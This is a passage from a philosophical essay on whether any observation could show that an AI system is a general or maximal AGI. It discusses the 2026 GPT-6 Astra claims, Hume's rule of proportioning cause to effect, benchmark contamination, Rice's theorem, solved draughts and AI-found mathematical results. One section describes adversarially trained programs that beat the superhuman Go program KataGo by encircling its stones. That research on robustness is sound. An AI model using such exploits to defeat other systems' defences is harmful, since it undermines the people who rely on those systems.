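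A more serious problem is that the answers consider each missing ability separately. For each ability that LLMs lack, there may be a plainly intelligent human who lacks it too. But Hawking, who could hardly move, formed his own goals and went on learning from experience. David Duffy, another commenter, compares LLMs to people with neurological deficits, such as the memory loss of Korsakoff's syndrome, and thinks such people can still be generally intelligent. He may be right, but no human case settles whether a system with all of these gaps at once is generally intelligent. And if defenders can excuse any failure by finding a human who shares it, it is hard to say what observation would count against their view.

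### Brockman and Huang on GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* also quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there". According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition of AGI and ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that a few days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived".

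AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Brockman was fairly open about this, describing AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. Huang had already announced AGI in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, and if he was right then, Astra did not bring AGI about.

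Unlike the test results, the two statements are very weak evidence. OpenAI sells the model and Nvidia sells the chips that OpenAI trained it on, so both men might well have said much the same even if the claim were false.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", a definition neither statement used. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* quotes it and gives Astra's scores on tests of such work: 72.6 per cent on one that involves operating a computer, 59.3 per cent on realistic office tasks, and 41.4 per cent on automating workflows with several steps. These scores are impressive for a machine working largely alone, but they don't show how well people would have done on the same tasks, so they can't establish that Astra outperforms humans at most of them. Brockman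 also pointed to a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a test set in unfamiliar game-like worlds, but the organisation that runs the test said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI.

### Performance on tasks and general intelligence

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and the psychologist Gary Marcus replied to Chen and colleagues in *Nature* and published a longer version online. They argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on many tasks isn't enough for general intelligence. They say the term originally meant flexible competence that carries over to new situations, and that benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) leave most of that out. Developers also train models on material that resembles the tests. Marcus and his colleagues cite medical research in which models stayed accurate when key information was removed, but became unstable when conditions changed slightly.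 A test isn't measuring medical reasoning if a model can get the right answer without the facts that the answer depends on.

Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite analyses from 2023 in which AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical jobs, but the models of 2023 are long out of date. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. That is a forecast about the economy, and firms can be slow to adopt a system for reasons unrelated to its intelligence.

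They also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a classic experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, including photographs they hadn't seen before. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly. But the pigeons did only one task, and Chen and colleagues rely on success across many kinds of task, which is harder to dismiss.

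A better example comes from a study in which LLMs and people rated the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the models stayed confident while people lowered their confidence or withheld judgement. This difference in how they judge was visible in their behaviour, so the objection is that the usual tests examine too little behaviour, not that behaviour can never reveal general intelligence.

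Observations could therefore satisfy these critics. Testers would write new tasks after a model's training had ended, change the conditions, leave out information, and check whether the model detected the changes. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks, and AGI Society reports that the two would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he is confident that people will find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" at which Astra fails. He could also turn out to be wrong, if many people searched hard for such things and found none.

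Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney says that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra against. Before test results could persuade her, somebody would have to supply a definition that specifies the relevant humans, tasks and tools. Chen and colleagues would answer that we can recognise clear cases without exact boundaries. We can do so for an adult human and a pocket calculator, but people who know the evidence well disagree about Astra, which suggests that it isn't yet a clear case.

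### Intelligence and its simulation

The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a more radical objection in the comments on Daily Nous, that good output alone can never show that a system is intelligent. He imagines a table that lists every possible conversation up to some length, with a sensible reply to each. A machine that only looks up replies in this table could pass any typed test, yet nobody would call the machine intelligent, though the people who filled in the table would be.

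Such a table could not exist. It would need about 10⁹⁰ entries even if the interrogator chose from just 1,000 messages at each of 30 turns, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts this but thinks it is irrelevant, because he is asking what intelligence is. That seems right as an argument about definitions, but the table's size matters a great deal when judging evidence. Anyone who watches a real machine hold a long conversation can be certain that it isn't using the table, so the table doesn't weaken the conversation as evidence. Maudlin also cites LLMs as proof that an unintelligent system can produce good output without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

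His other argument is stronger. He says we can usually recognise real fruit at a glance in a grocer's shop, but not if we know that many people have been making convincing imitations. Suppose that one in 10,000 apples in an ordinary shop is wax, that half the apples in a theatre's props room are wax, and that the wax ones look perfect. After a glance, the odds that an apple is real are still 9,999 to 1 in the shop but only even in the props room. We know that developers trained LLMs to produce text like ours, so it isn't biased to treat fluent conversation as weaker evidence of intelligence in an LLM than in a stranger.

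But in the props room, we could cut an apple open to check whether it was real. The equivalent for LLMs would be a task that an imitation couldn't do. Someone can write text that looks like a proof without being able to prove anything, but if every step is valid, the text is a proof, however it was written. Maudlin's objection therefore matters less for capability and generality, which concern what a system does, than for words like "understanding".

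Another commenter asked Maudlin whether any output, however good, would persuade him, and he said no. He would want good reason to think that the system does something appropriately similar to what we do when we think. Evidence about a model's internal workings could in principle provide that reason, but as he says, we don't understand how we think, so nobody can yet say which similarities would be enough. His standard would also be awkward to apply to a maximal system, since a machine far better than us at everything might well work very differently.

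### From human level to maximal

Johnson quotes Chen's complaint that people often confuse general intelligence with superintelligence, and his conclusion that LLMs have general intelligence insofar as individual humans do. If Chen and colleagues are right, LLMs have general intelligence at the human level, but it doesn't follow that any LLM surpasses all humans, let alone all other machines. The cascade also contains no test of benevolence.

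A system can also reach a level of ability without being the best system. If twenty models can do expert work in many fields, all twenty have reached the expert level, even though only one is the best. Even a revolutionary discovery would only place a system above most humans. Some people set a much lower bar for generality. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were general though barely articulate. In his view, the first AGIs were nowhere near maximal, and later models surpassed them long ago.

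The comment's defence of LLMs counts against calling them maximal. Chen and colleagues can excuse hallucinations because humans make mistakes too, but a system that hallucinated less and did everything else equally well would surpass the LLMs they defend, and nothing suggests that such a system is impossible.

Astra itself shows how far apart the two claims are. OpenAI called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", which compares it with every other model in existence. Yet when Tom's Hardware covered the release, Fable 5.1, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, still ranked first on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and said that an internal model more capable than Astra had generated it.

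## The view that no observation could establish it

Some sceptics think no test could be good enough, whereas most critics of Chen and colleagues want better tests. Some of these sceptics argue that a finite record can't show an unlimited ability, an argument much older than computers. Others hold that AGI is mathematically impossible, so any impressive score must have a different explanation. A more technical argument is that "this system is an AGI" has no definite meaning until somebody states the tasks, and that even then no general procedure could check it.

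### Hume's scale

In section XI of David Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), a friend of Hume's imagines Epicurus defending himself before the people of Athens, who infer from the order of nature that the gods are perfect. The friend answers that we must proportion a cause to its effect. Suppose a ten-ounce body rises in one pan of a scale. The weight in the other pan must exceed ten ounces, but we have no reason to think it exceeds a hundred.

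The friend applies this rule to power, intelligence and benevolence. If gods made the world, they have as much of each as the world displays, and crediting them with more is flattery. The rule applies to the range of abilities as well as their degree. Nobody could learn from one picture by the Greek painter Zeuxis that he was also a sculptor or an architect. By the same rule, a machine's proof of a hard theorem shows that it can do mathematics at least that hard, but not that it can do much harder mathematics or run a hospital.

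Kant argues in *Critique of Pure Reason* that the argument from design supports at most a very great cause of the world's order, never a highest one. Calling the cause "very great" only compares it with the person admiring the work. Kant thinks experience can't show that a cause is the highest, so people who want to prove a highest being argue from concepts instead. This leads them back to the ontological argument, which he rejects. Someone who sees a machine beat every rival and concludes that nothing could beat it makes a similar jump.

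Hume's friend slightly overstates his case. Suppose the hidden weight is 5, 20, 50 or 200 ounces, each equally likely. When it raises the ten-ounce body, we can rule out 5 ounces, and the probability of each remaining weight rises from a quarter to a third. So we have some evidence that it exceeds a hundred ounces. But we have no evidence for 200 ounces over 20, because either would have raised the body. Likewise, no finite record of successes is evidence for an unlimited ability over a limited one that would have produced the same record. To favor either, we need a reason to think it more probable before we look at the record.

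### Whether simplicity can break the tie

The philosopher Richard Swinburne offers such a reason. In *The Argument from Design*, Swinburne (1968) had already rejected Hume's rule, arguing that it would end science because a scientist who said only that a cause had whatever it takes to produce its effect would add nothing to our knowledge. But he agreed with Hume that the order of the world doesn't by itself show that its designer is omnipotent.

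Swinburne (2005), in *Prior Probabilities in the Argument From Fine Tuning*, argues that simpler hypotheses are more probable, other things being equal, and that an infinite degree of a property is simpler than a large finite one. We can understand an infinite speed as one greater than any number of units, without having to grasp an enormous number. He says scientists preferred to assume that light had an infinite speed, rather than a particular speed such as 300,000 kilometres per second, until they found data that were very improbable on that assumption. Swinburne (2012), in *Bayes, God, and the Multiverse*, similarly treats omnipotence as simpler than a large but limited degree of power.

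The speed of light is an awkward example for Swinburne because it turned out to be finite. He claims only that infinity is the better starting point, so this doesn't refute him, but other philosophers dispute even that claim. Beaudoin, in *On Some Criticisms of Hume’s Principle of Proportioning Cause to Effect*, objects that the number we give to a quantity may depend on an arbitrary choice of units, and that physicists usually try to remove infinite values from their theories. Langtry (2011), in *Swinburne on the Simplicity of Theism*, argues that Swinburne's general account of simplicity fails because it relies on a deeply problematic notion of postulating a property. Miller (2015), in *Is theism a simple hypothesis?*, defends Swinburne by appealing to scientists' preference for universal laws. A law that all bodies attract each other seems more credible than one that exempts a few bodies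 for no reason.

Even if Swinburne is right about God, his own criteria count against applying the argument to a machine. He says that a narrow hypothesis, such as one about the mass of a planet orbiting a distant star, has to fit an immense amount of background evidence about how similar objects behave. Simplicity alone is decisive only when a hypothesis covers so much that no background evidence is left for it to fit. A claim about a computer in a data centre is narrow, so it has to fit the great deal we already know about computers.

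Swinburne also limits the preference for infinity to degrees of a property, such as speed. It doesn't apply to numbers of separate things, so astronomers shouldn't postulate more planets than they need. A large AI system gets its computing power from a number of separate chips.

Beaudoin quotes the idea, from one of Swinburne's books, that a finite limit "cries out for an explanation" in a way that limitlessness does not. A machine's limit is easy to explain. A computer with one terabyte of memory has eight trillion bits, so it can't hold an arbitrary number of ten trillion digits, which would need about 33 trillion bits. Its owner can buy more memory, but that only raises the limit.

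Simplicity can still support a more modest generalisation. Suppose an engineer knows how a calculator's circuits work and has seen it add a few hundred pairs of ten-digit numbers correctly. She can reasonably infer that it adds all such pairs correctly, because the alternative, that it fails on one pair she hasn't tried, is more complicated and has nothing else in its favour. Hume's friend would allow this, since he accepts that a human footprint in the sand is evidence of a second foot, because we know from other experience that humans have two. Beaudoin makes the same point with a man called Joseph. Even if we know only that Joseph has lifted a magazine, we can assume he could lift something heavier, because we know roughly how strong grown men are.

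But we also know from the same background knowledge that Joseph can't lift a house. Beaudoin observes that every agent we have seen has had some upper limit. Knowing how a machine works may therefore justify predicting that it will succeed well beyond the tasks anyone has tested, but also give us good reason to expect it to eventually fail as the tasks get harder.

A scale can also reveal an upper limit. If the pans balance exactly, the hidden weight is no heavier than the known one. Beaudoin points out that this inference works for an agent only if we know the agent is trying as hard as it can. A machine that fails a task may have lacked a tool or spent too little time on it, so a single failure doesn't show where its limit is.

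Hume's argument shows that observation alone could not reveal an unlimited ability. But a system can be maximal without having an unlimited ability, just as a ten-ounce weight can be the heaviest in a shop.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject all such evidence on different grounds, arguing that AGI is impossible and so could never be observed. A computer can only run algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model. Human intelligence, they say, comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings. They use "complex system" to mean one that evolves, depends on its context, and has no fixed space of possible states. Mathematics can model such a system only partially and for limited purposes, so no program can reproduce its behaviour. Faster computers wouldn't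 help, because the model would still be missing.

The formal part of their argument concerns ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The two factors average 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins one round and loses the next has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of their starting wealth, a loss of about 5 per cent a round.

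The two averages diverge widely over many rounds. If each player starts with £100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about £13,150, while a player who wins exactly half the rounds has about 52 pence. Only about 14 per cent of players finish with more than £100, and a few enormous fortunes account for most of the average.

Landgrebe and Smith think machine learning has a related problem. Developers train a model by reducing its average error on past examples. Statistical theory guarantees similar performance on new examples only if they come from the same distribution as the old ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition because it keeps producing situations that past data don't represent.

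The gamble is easy to model, since a few lines of arithmetic predict both its average and its typical result. Landgrebe and Smith accept that we can't generalise from this simple case to real complex systems. The argument therefore depends on their further claim that nobody can model those systems well enough, and the lack of a statistical guarantee doesn't establish that claim. A weather forecaster, for example, may forecast well without a guarantee that next year will resemble the past.

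Landgrebe and Smith also say that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. But a brain, too, has only the past to learn from, including the evolutionary past. If the lack of a guarantee made success impossible, humans couldn't succeed either. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that the brain doesn't work by running a mathematical model. That may be true, but they need a separate reason to think that a system that does run one can't get equally good results.

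Landgrebe and Smith consider two theoretical replies. One relies on theorems showing that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. They fairly point out that such a theorem guarantees only that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it, and that it applies only if there is a stable function to approximate.

The other reply is that the brain is a physical system and that, according to the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. They reasonably answer that the principle is a conjecture, and that nobody can measure the initial state of the roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles a simulation would require. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would only reproduce a single course of events and couldn't forecast an open environment. This is much less convincing,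 because an exact simulation of a competent person would do what that person does, which is all that human-level AGI requires.

Landgrebe and Smith claim that people can't obtain the necessary models of a complex system. They say they don't claim that the system's dynamics are uncomputable once known. Their claim is partly about what researchers and training methods will find, so it is hard to see how anyone could prove it by mathematics alone.

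### Contaminated benchmarks

If machines can't have general intelligence, something else must explain their high scores. Landgrebe and Smith's main explanation is contamination, which occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 40 per cent of the problems on a test by itself and has memorised the answers to half the test. It will score 100 per cent on the memorised half and 40 per cent on the rest, for a total of 70 per cent. Someone who sees only the total can't distinguish this model from one that solves 70 per cent of the problems by itself.

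Landgrebe and Smith's chief example is SWE-bench, a test of 2,294 real software problems from public code repositories. Developers commonly reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set that people had checked, and the best systems scored nearly 80 per cent. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting these scores. According to Landgrebe and Smith, OpenAI's evaluators had audited 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found material flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). The evaluators also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory.

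Some of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, which makes a model's score too low, while memorised solutions make it too high. The 59.4 per cent figure doesn't apply to the whole test, because the auditors chose problems that a strong model had struggled with. The audit is a good reason to distrust the scores, but it doesn't show how far the models' real ability was above or below them.

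Landgrebe and Smith also compare these results with those on SWE-bench Pro, a later test that includes code from private sources. Leading models scored roughly 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro when it came out, while comparable models scored above 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. As they acknowledge, the newer test also has longer and harder tasks, so contamination can't explain the whole difference.

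Contamination is hard to detect in general. Landgrebe and Smith describe an experiment in which researchers hid one of the wrong answers to a multiple-choice question and some commercial models guessed it, which is difficult to explain unless the models had seen the question. They also cite a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable detection method.

Scores can mislead even without leaked answers. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous answers from two models, some companies privately tried many versions of a model and published only the best result. If a company tries 20 equally good versions and chance moves each rating up or down by about 10 points, the highest rating will be about 19 points too high on average. Landgrebe and Smith see all this as a case of Goodhart's law, commonly stated as the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes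 a target.

### New results and the impossibility claim

The open mathematical problems that AI systems solved in 2026 had no published answers that could leak into the training data, so the contamination objection doesn't apply to these results. When a computer checks each step of a proof, the result also doesn't depend on graders, who may prefer long or confident answers. But the solved problems aren't a random sample. A developer that announces ten solutions may not say how many problems its system attempted, so the results show that the system can solve some hard problems, but not how often it succeeds.

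They don't refute Landgrebe and Smith's main thesis, however, because mathematical problems have explicit rules, and the thesis concerns open-ended environments in which the situation keeps changing. A better test would give a system a job, such as running a small company for a year in a market that changed after the system's training ended, and compare it with capable people doing the same job. If systems did as well as the people across many such jobs, it would be hard to maintain that machines can't cope with changing environments.

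Landgrebe and Smith concede that flawed benchmarks are no evidence that AGI is impossible, but they predict that tests with continually renewed, unseen material will show that machines fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material". (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes.) Taken literally, this prediction is already false. With only 1,000 common words there are 10⁶⁰ sequences of 20 words, so nearly every long question is a new sequence, and models answer such questions every day. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean situations that are new in some deeper way. To make that a fair prediction, they would have to say in advance which situations count, so that nobody could later reclassify a success as something the model had effectively seen before.

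They also say they are confident that any test of reliability under changing conditions would itself become a target for optimisation. This is hard to reconcile with their prediction, which requires tests that resist optimisation. If no such test is possible, a machine's success can never count against their thesis, but its failure can't confirm their prediction.

### Claims that leave out the tasks

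Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a claim to have built an AGI is undefined, and so neither true nor false, unless it specifies a set of tasks, the probability of each task, a way to score performance, and limits on resources such as time and memory. He does not argue that AGI is impossible. His definition then imposes nine requirements, including success on most tasks, quick learning, and accurate reports of the system's own confidence.

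Suppose a system succeeds on 95 per cent of written tasks and 20 per cent of tasks with a robot arm, and that an AGI must succeed on 80 per cent overall. If nine tasks in ten are written, the system succeeds on 87.5 per cent and qualifies, but if only half are written, it succeeds on 57.5 per cent and doesn't. The time limit matters just as much. A program that checks all possible proofs in order of length will eventually prove any provable statement, but in a day it will prove almost nothing of interest.

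This is a useful demand, and the statements by Brockman and Huang clearly don't meet it. But Majumdar goes too far when he concludes that no claim of general competence can be independent of the task distribution. One of his own theorems shows that the lowest average a system can get, under any weighting of a finite list of tasks, is its score on its worst task. So a system that scores at least 80 per cent on every task averages at least 80 per cent under any weighting. Someone still has to choose the tasks, and Majumdar is right that a long and varied list will usually contain one on which the system does badly.

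He also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can make a system stop being an AGI, but his proof requires a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If the definition allows failure on 5 per cent of tasks, a system is disqualified when the distribution changes so that 6 per cent of tasks are new ones it always fails. But if the system currently fails on 2 per cent, a change of 1 percentage point can raise this to 3 per cent at most, and the system still qualifies. A very small change can disqualify only a system that is already very close to the limit.

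### Rice's theorem

Majumdar's other main argument is that no computable procedure can certify AGI. It relies on a theorem H. G. Rice published in 1953 about properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

A perfect AGI certifier, meaning a procedure that correctly decides whether any given program is an AGI, would solve the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose somebody had a perfect certifier and one genuine AGI program. They could write a combined program that first runs some other program and, if that program stops, behaves exactly like the AGI. If the other program runs forever, the combined program never does anything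 useful, so it isn't an AGI. They could therefore use the certifier on the combined program to find out whether the other program stops. Since no procedure can do that for every program, no perfect certifier exists.

Majumdar concludes that a system can't in general certify that it is an AGI, or that an improved successor is one. He considers self-improvement plans that depend on such a check ill-posed.

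Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it allows proofs about particular programs. For example, a programmer can prove that a certain short program sorts every list correctly, even though no procedure can decide this for all programs. A comparable proof about a large language model would be extraordinarily difficult because the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, not because of Rice's theorem.

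The theorem is also in some tension with Majumdar's definition, because the argument about the combined program depends on letting programs run without a time limit, whereas his definition includes a budget. Suppose the definition covers 10,000 tasks and allows an hour for each. A tester could run any program on every task, stop it after an hour, and count the successes. This would take a little over a year on one computer, but it would always end, and it would give the right answer for programs that don't act at random. The difficulty returns if the list of tasks is infinite, because the tester can't run them all.

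In that case, testers can use statistics. If they draw 10,000 tasks at random from the stated distribution after the developers have finished the system, its success rate on them will probably be within about 1 percentage point of its true rate. Majumdar provides a formula for what happens if the system has instead learned from the tasks in the sample. The expected difference between the measured average and the true one is at most

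$$\sqrt{\frac{2I}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of tasks and *I* measures how much information about them the system has absorbed. If *I* is zero, the test is fair on average. If the system has absorbed 50 units, or about 72 bits, the formula allows an average error of up to 10 percentage points on 10,000 tasks. This is a precise version of the worry about contamination, and it suggests the same remedy, which is to choose the test tasks after training has ended.

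Majumdar also claims that no finite record can settle whether a system is an AGI for every possible distribution. His proof compares a distribution in which a task that the system fails never occurs with one in which it occurs slightly more often than the definition allows. But if the task makes up 6 per cent of the second distribution, the probability that 100 random draws all miss it is only about 0.2 per cent, so a modest record would usually be enough to tell the two apart. Testers can't distinguish a failure rate exactly at the permitted limit from one very slightly above it, but measurements of height and weight have the same limitation and people still use them.

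Majumdar's demand for precision is stricter for a maximal AGI, because the claim must also specify which systems the AGI is being compared with. If these are all possible programs, Rice's theorem rules out one way to check the claim, because no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it meets a given standard of behaviour that sets no limit on running time.

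## Capability: when a maximum can be observed

No procedure can check every possible program, but sometimes such a check is unnecessary. If a proof shows that nothing can exceed some limit at a task, and we see a system reach that limit, we know that nothing surpasses the system at that task. This respects Hume's rule because we infer from the observation only that the system reached the limit, and rely on the proof to conclude that nothing can do better.

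Suppose a mathematician proves that no route through 50 towns is shorter than 3,000 kilometres, and a program finds a route of exactly 3,000. Checking that route is enough to establish that no program can find a shorter one. A maximum is harder to observe in games, because a win shows only what happened against one opponent. A player reaches the limit in a game only if it gets the best possible result whatever the opponent does, and establishing this also requires a proof.

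### A solved game

In 1963 a draughts program by Arthur Samuel, a pioneer of machine learning, won a single game against a capable player. People exaggerated the win over the years, until some claimed that computers had solved draughts. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) recall this episode in *Checkers Is Solved*, which presents the real solution, a proof that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

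Draughts has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, too many to examine one at a time, so the team worked from both ends of the game. They computed the result of perfect play for every position with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten, and stored the results for these 39 trillion positions in a database. Each new position led either to one whose result they already knew or to a repetition, which is a draw. Other programs searched forward from the start of the game until they reached positions in the database.

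The forward search covered roughly 10¹⁴ positions, or about one in five million of the game's positions, because the proof could skip most moves. To prove that Black can at least draw, the team needed only one good Black move in each position, provided that it works against every White reply. Black can open by moving from square 9 to square 13. One of White's seven replies leads to a proven draw, and against the other six Black gets at least a draw. To prove that Black can't do better, the team found, for each of the six other opening moves, a single White reply that stops Black from winning.

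The resulting program can get at least a draw with either colour against any opponent, including players that nobody has built yet. No player can guarantee a better result, because a player who could force a win against everyone would have to beat this program. Accepting this still requires trusting a very long computation, though Schaeffer and colleagues checked the results for consistency and had some of them verified independently.

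Even here, only the guarantee is maximal, because the proof doesn't have to show how to win after the opponent blunders. Of two programs that never lose, one could draw all its games against ten beginners, while the other wins eight and draws two. Both have the best possible guarantee, but if the tasks are games against these beginners, the second program surpasses the first.

### Beating everyone at Go

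The team's earlier program, Chinook, was stronger than all human players by 1996, eleven years before anyone could show that a draughts program was unbeatable. The best Go programs also play far above human level, but nobody has proved that they play perfectly, and at least one turned out to be very far from perfect.

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and described the results in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It eventually won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. It let KataGo build a ring of connected stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo responded too late to save the stones.

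The attacking program was otherwise a poor player. Human amateurs beat the program, the program beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, so a ranking by who beats whom has nobody at the top. People could learn the trick too. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others: repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. The defences helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won most of their games against each defended system.

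KataGo had played millions of games against itself without correcting this weakness. A clean record is good evidence only about situations like those in the record. A fatal position that comes up in one normal game in a million will probably never appear in the record, but an opponent who knows about it can steer towards it in every game. A sceptic should therefore give more weight to a search for weaknesses that finds none than to a long run of wins. Even such a search isn't proof, because the next attacker may try something new. No attacker can beat the draughts program, because the proof covers everything an opponent might do.

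### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Mathematical problems can also have proved limits, and in 2026 an AI system reached one and proved that it was the limit. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices, or grids of numbers, by the textbook method takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. By applying it repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices, he reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. For matrices with 1,024 rows, this reduces the multiplications needed from about 1.07 billion to 282 million, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*.

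A smaller exponent means that the work grows more slowly as the matrices get larger. The exponent can't be below 2, because the answer has *n*² entries. Researchers spent decades lowering the best known exponent to about 2.371, and in October 2026 OpenAI lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) then showed that no combination of the ingredients of such a proof gives a better exponent, though a different approach might still have reached 2.

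OpenAI's November proof showed that no exact method of multiplying matrices has an exponent below 9/4. Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the proof starts with a network that checks whether a list contains any repeats. If a method had an exponent below 9/4, one could repeatedly compress many such networks into one until the result was smaller than any network that can do the job, which is impossible. In September, the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun had claimed a construction with an exponent of 2. A computer has checked OpenAI's result on the exponent, so we can know that Sun's construction contains a mistake without finding it.

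The results on matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform show that methods can approach a bound, but not that any method attains it. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) defines the exponent as an infimum, the greatest number that is no larger than any exponent a method achieves. The October result provides methods with exponents as close to 9/4 as anyone likes, such as 2.2501 or 2.250001, but no method with an exponent of exactly 9/4. Kasanmascheff reports that OpenAI's work on the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, proves a minimum of about *N* times the square root of log *N* operations for *N* samples, and that circuits can approach this rate, but that nobody knows whether any circuit matches it.

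The exponent also doesn't determine which method is best for matrices of a particular size. OpenAI's paper argues that multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For 1,024 rows that is about 3 million, nearly a hundred times fewer than Strassen's method needs, and the smallest possible number could be anywhere in between. The October proof didn't construct an algorithm, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that the proof gives no size at which the new approach is competitive. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) has since given an explicit algorithm with the same bound.

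An unnamed internal OpenAI model produced both halves of the result. No system can find a better exponent, so the model has the best possible answer to this one question. But the limit applies only to methods of multiplying matrices, so another system might still find the same answer in a tenth of the time, or solve problems that this model can't.

### How a weaker judge can check a stronger system

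On many tasks, people can judge a mind much greater than their own, because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. The clearest case in 2026 was the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. It concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches or shrinks volumes near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another map of the same kind reverses the first.

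In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample. He had found it using the company's model Fable 5, as Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* relates. Baez (2026) gives the map:

$$F(x,y,z)=\begin{pmatrix} y^2(3xy+4)(xy+1)+z(xy+1)^3\\ 3xy^2(3xy+4)+3xz(xy+1)^2+y\\ 2x-x^3z-3x^2y\end{pmatrix}$$

The map's determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). The map has no inverse because that output could have come from any of the three.

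A reader can check this with school arithmetic. At the second point, for example, the last line of the formula is 2 − 13/2 + 9/2, which is 0. Checking the determinant takes longer but is routine. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified the example with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). The mathematician Terence Tao remarked on his blog What's new that the example is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force (*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, 2026).

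Checking isn't always easier if the judge insists on certainty. Suppose a machine claims that *C* is the product of two matrices *A* and *B*. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products*, proves that any method of checking this that never makes a mistake has the same exponent as doing the multiplication. (This is Chen Xiangle of Tsinghua University, not the Chen who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, and generative AI developed the core of the proof.)

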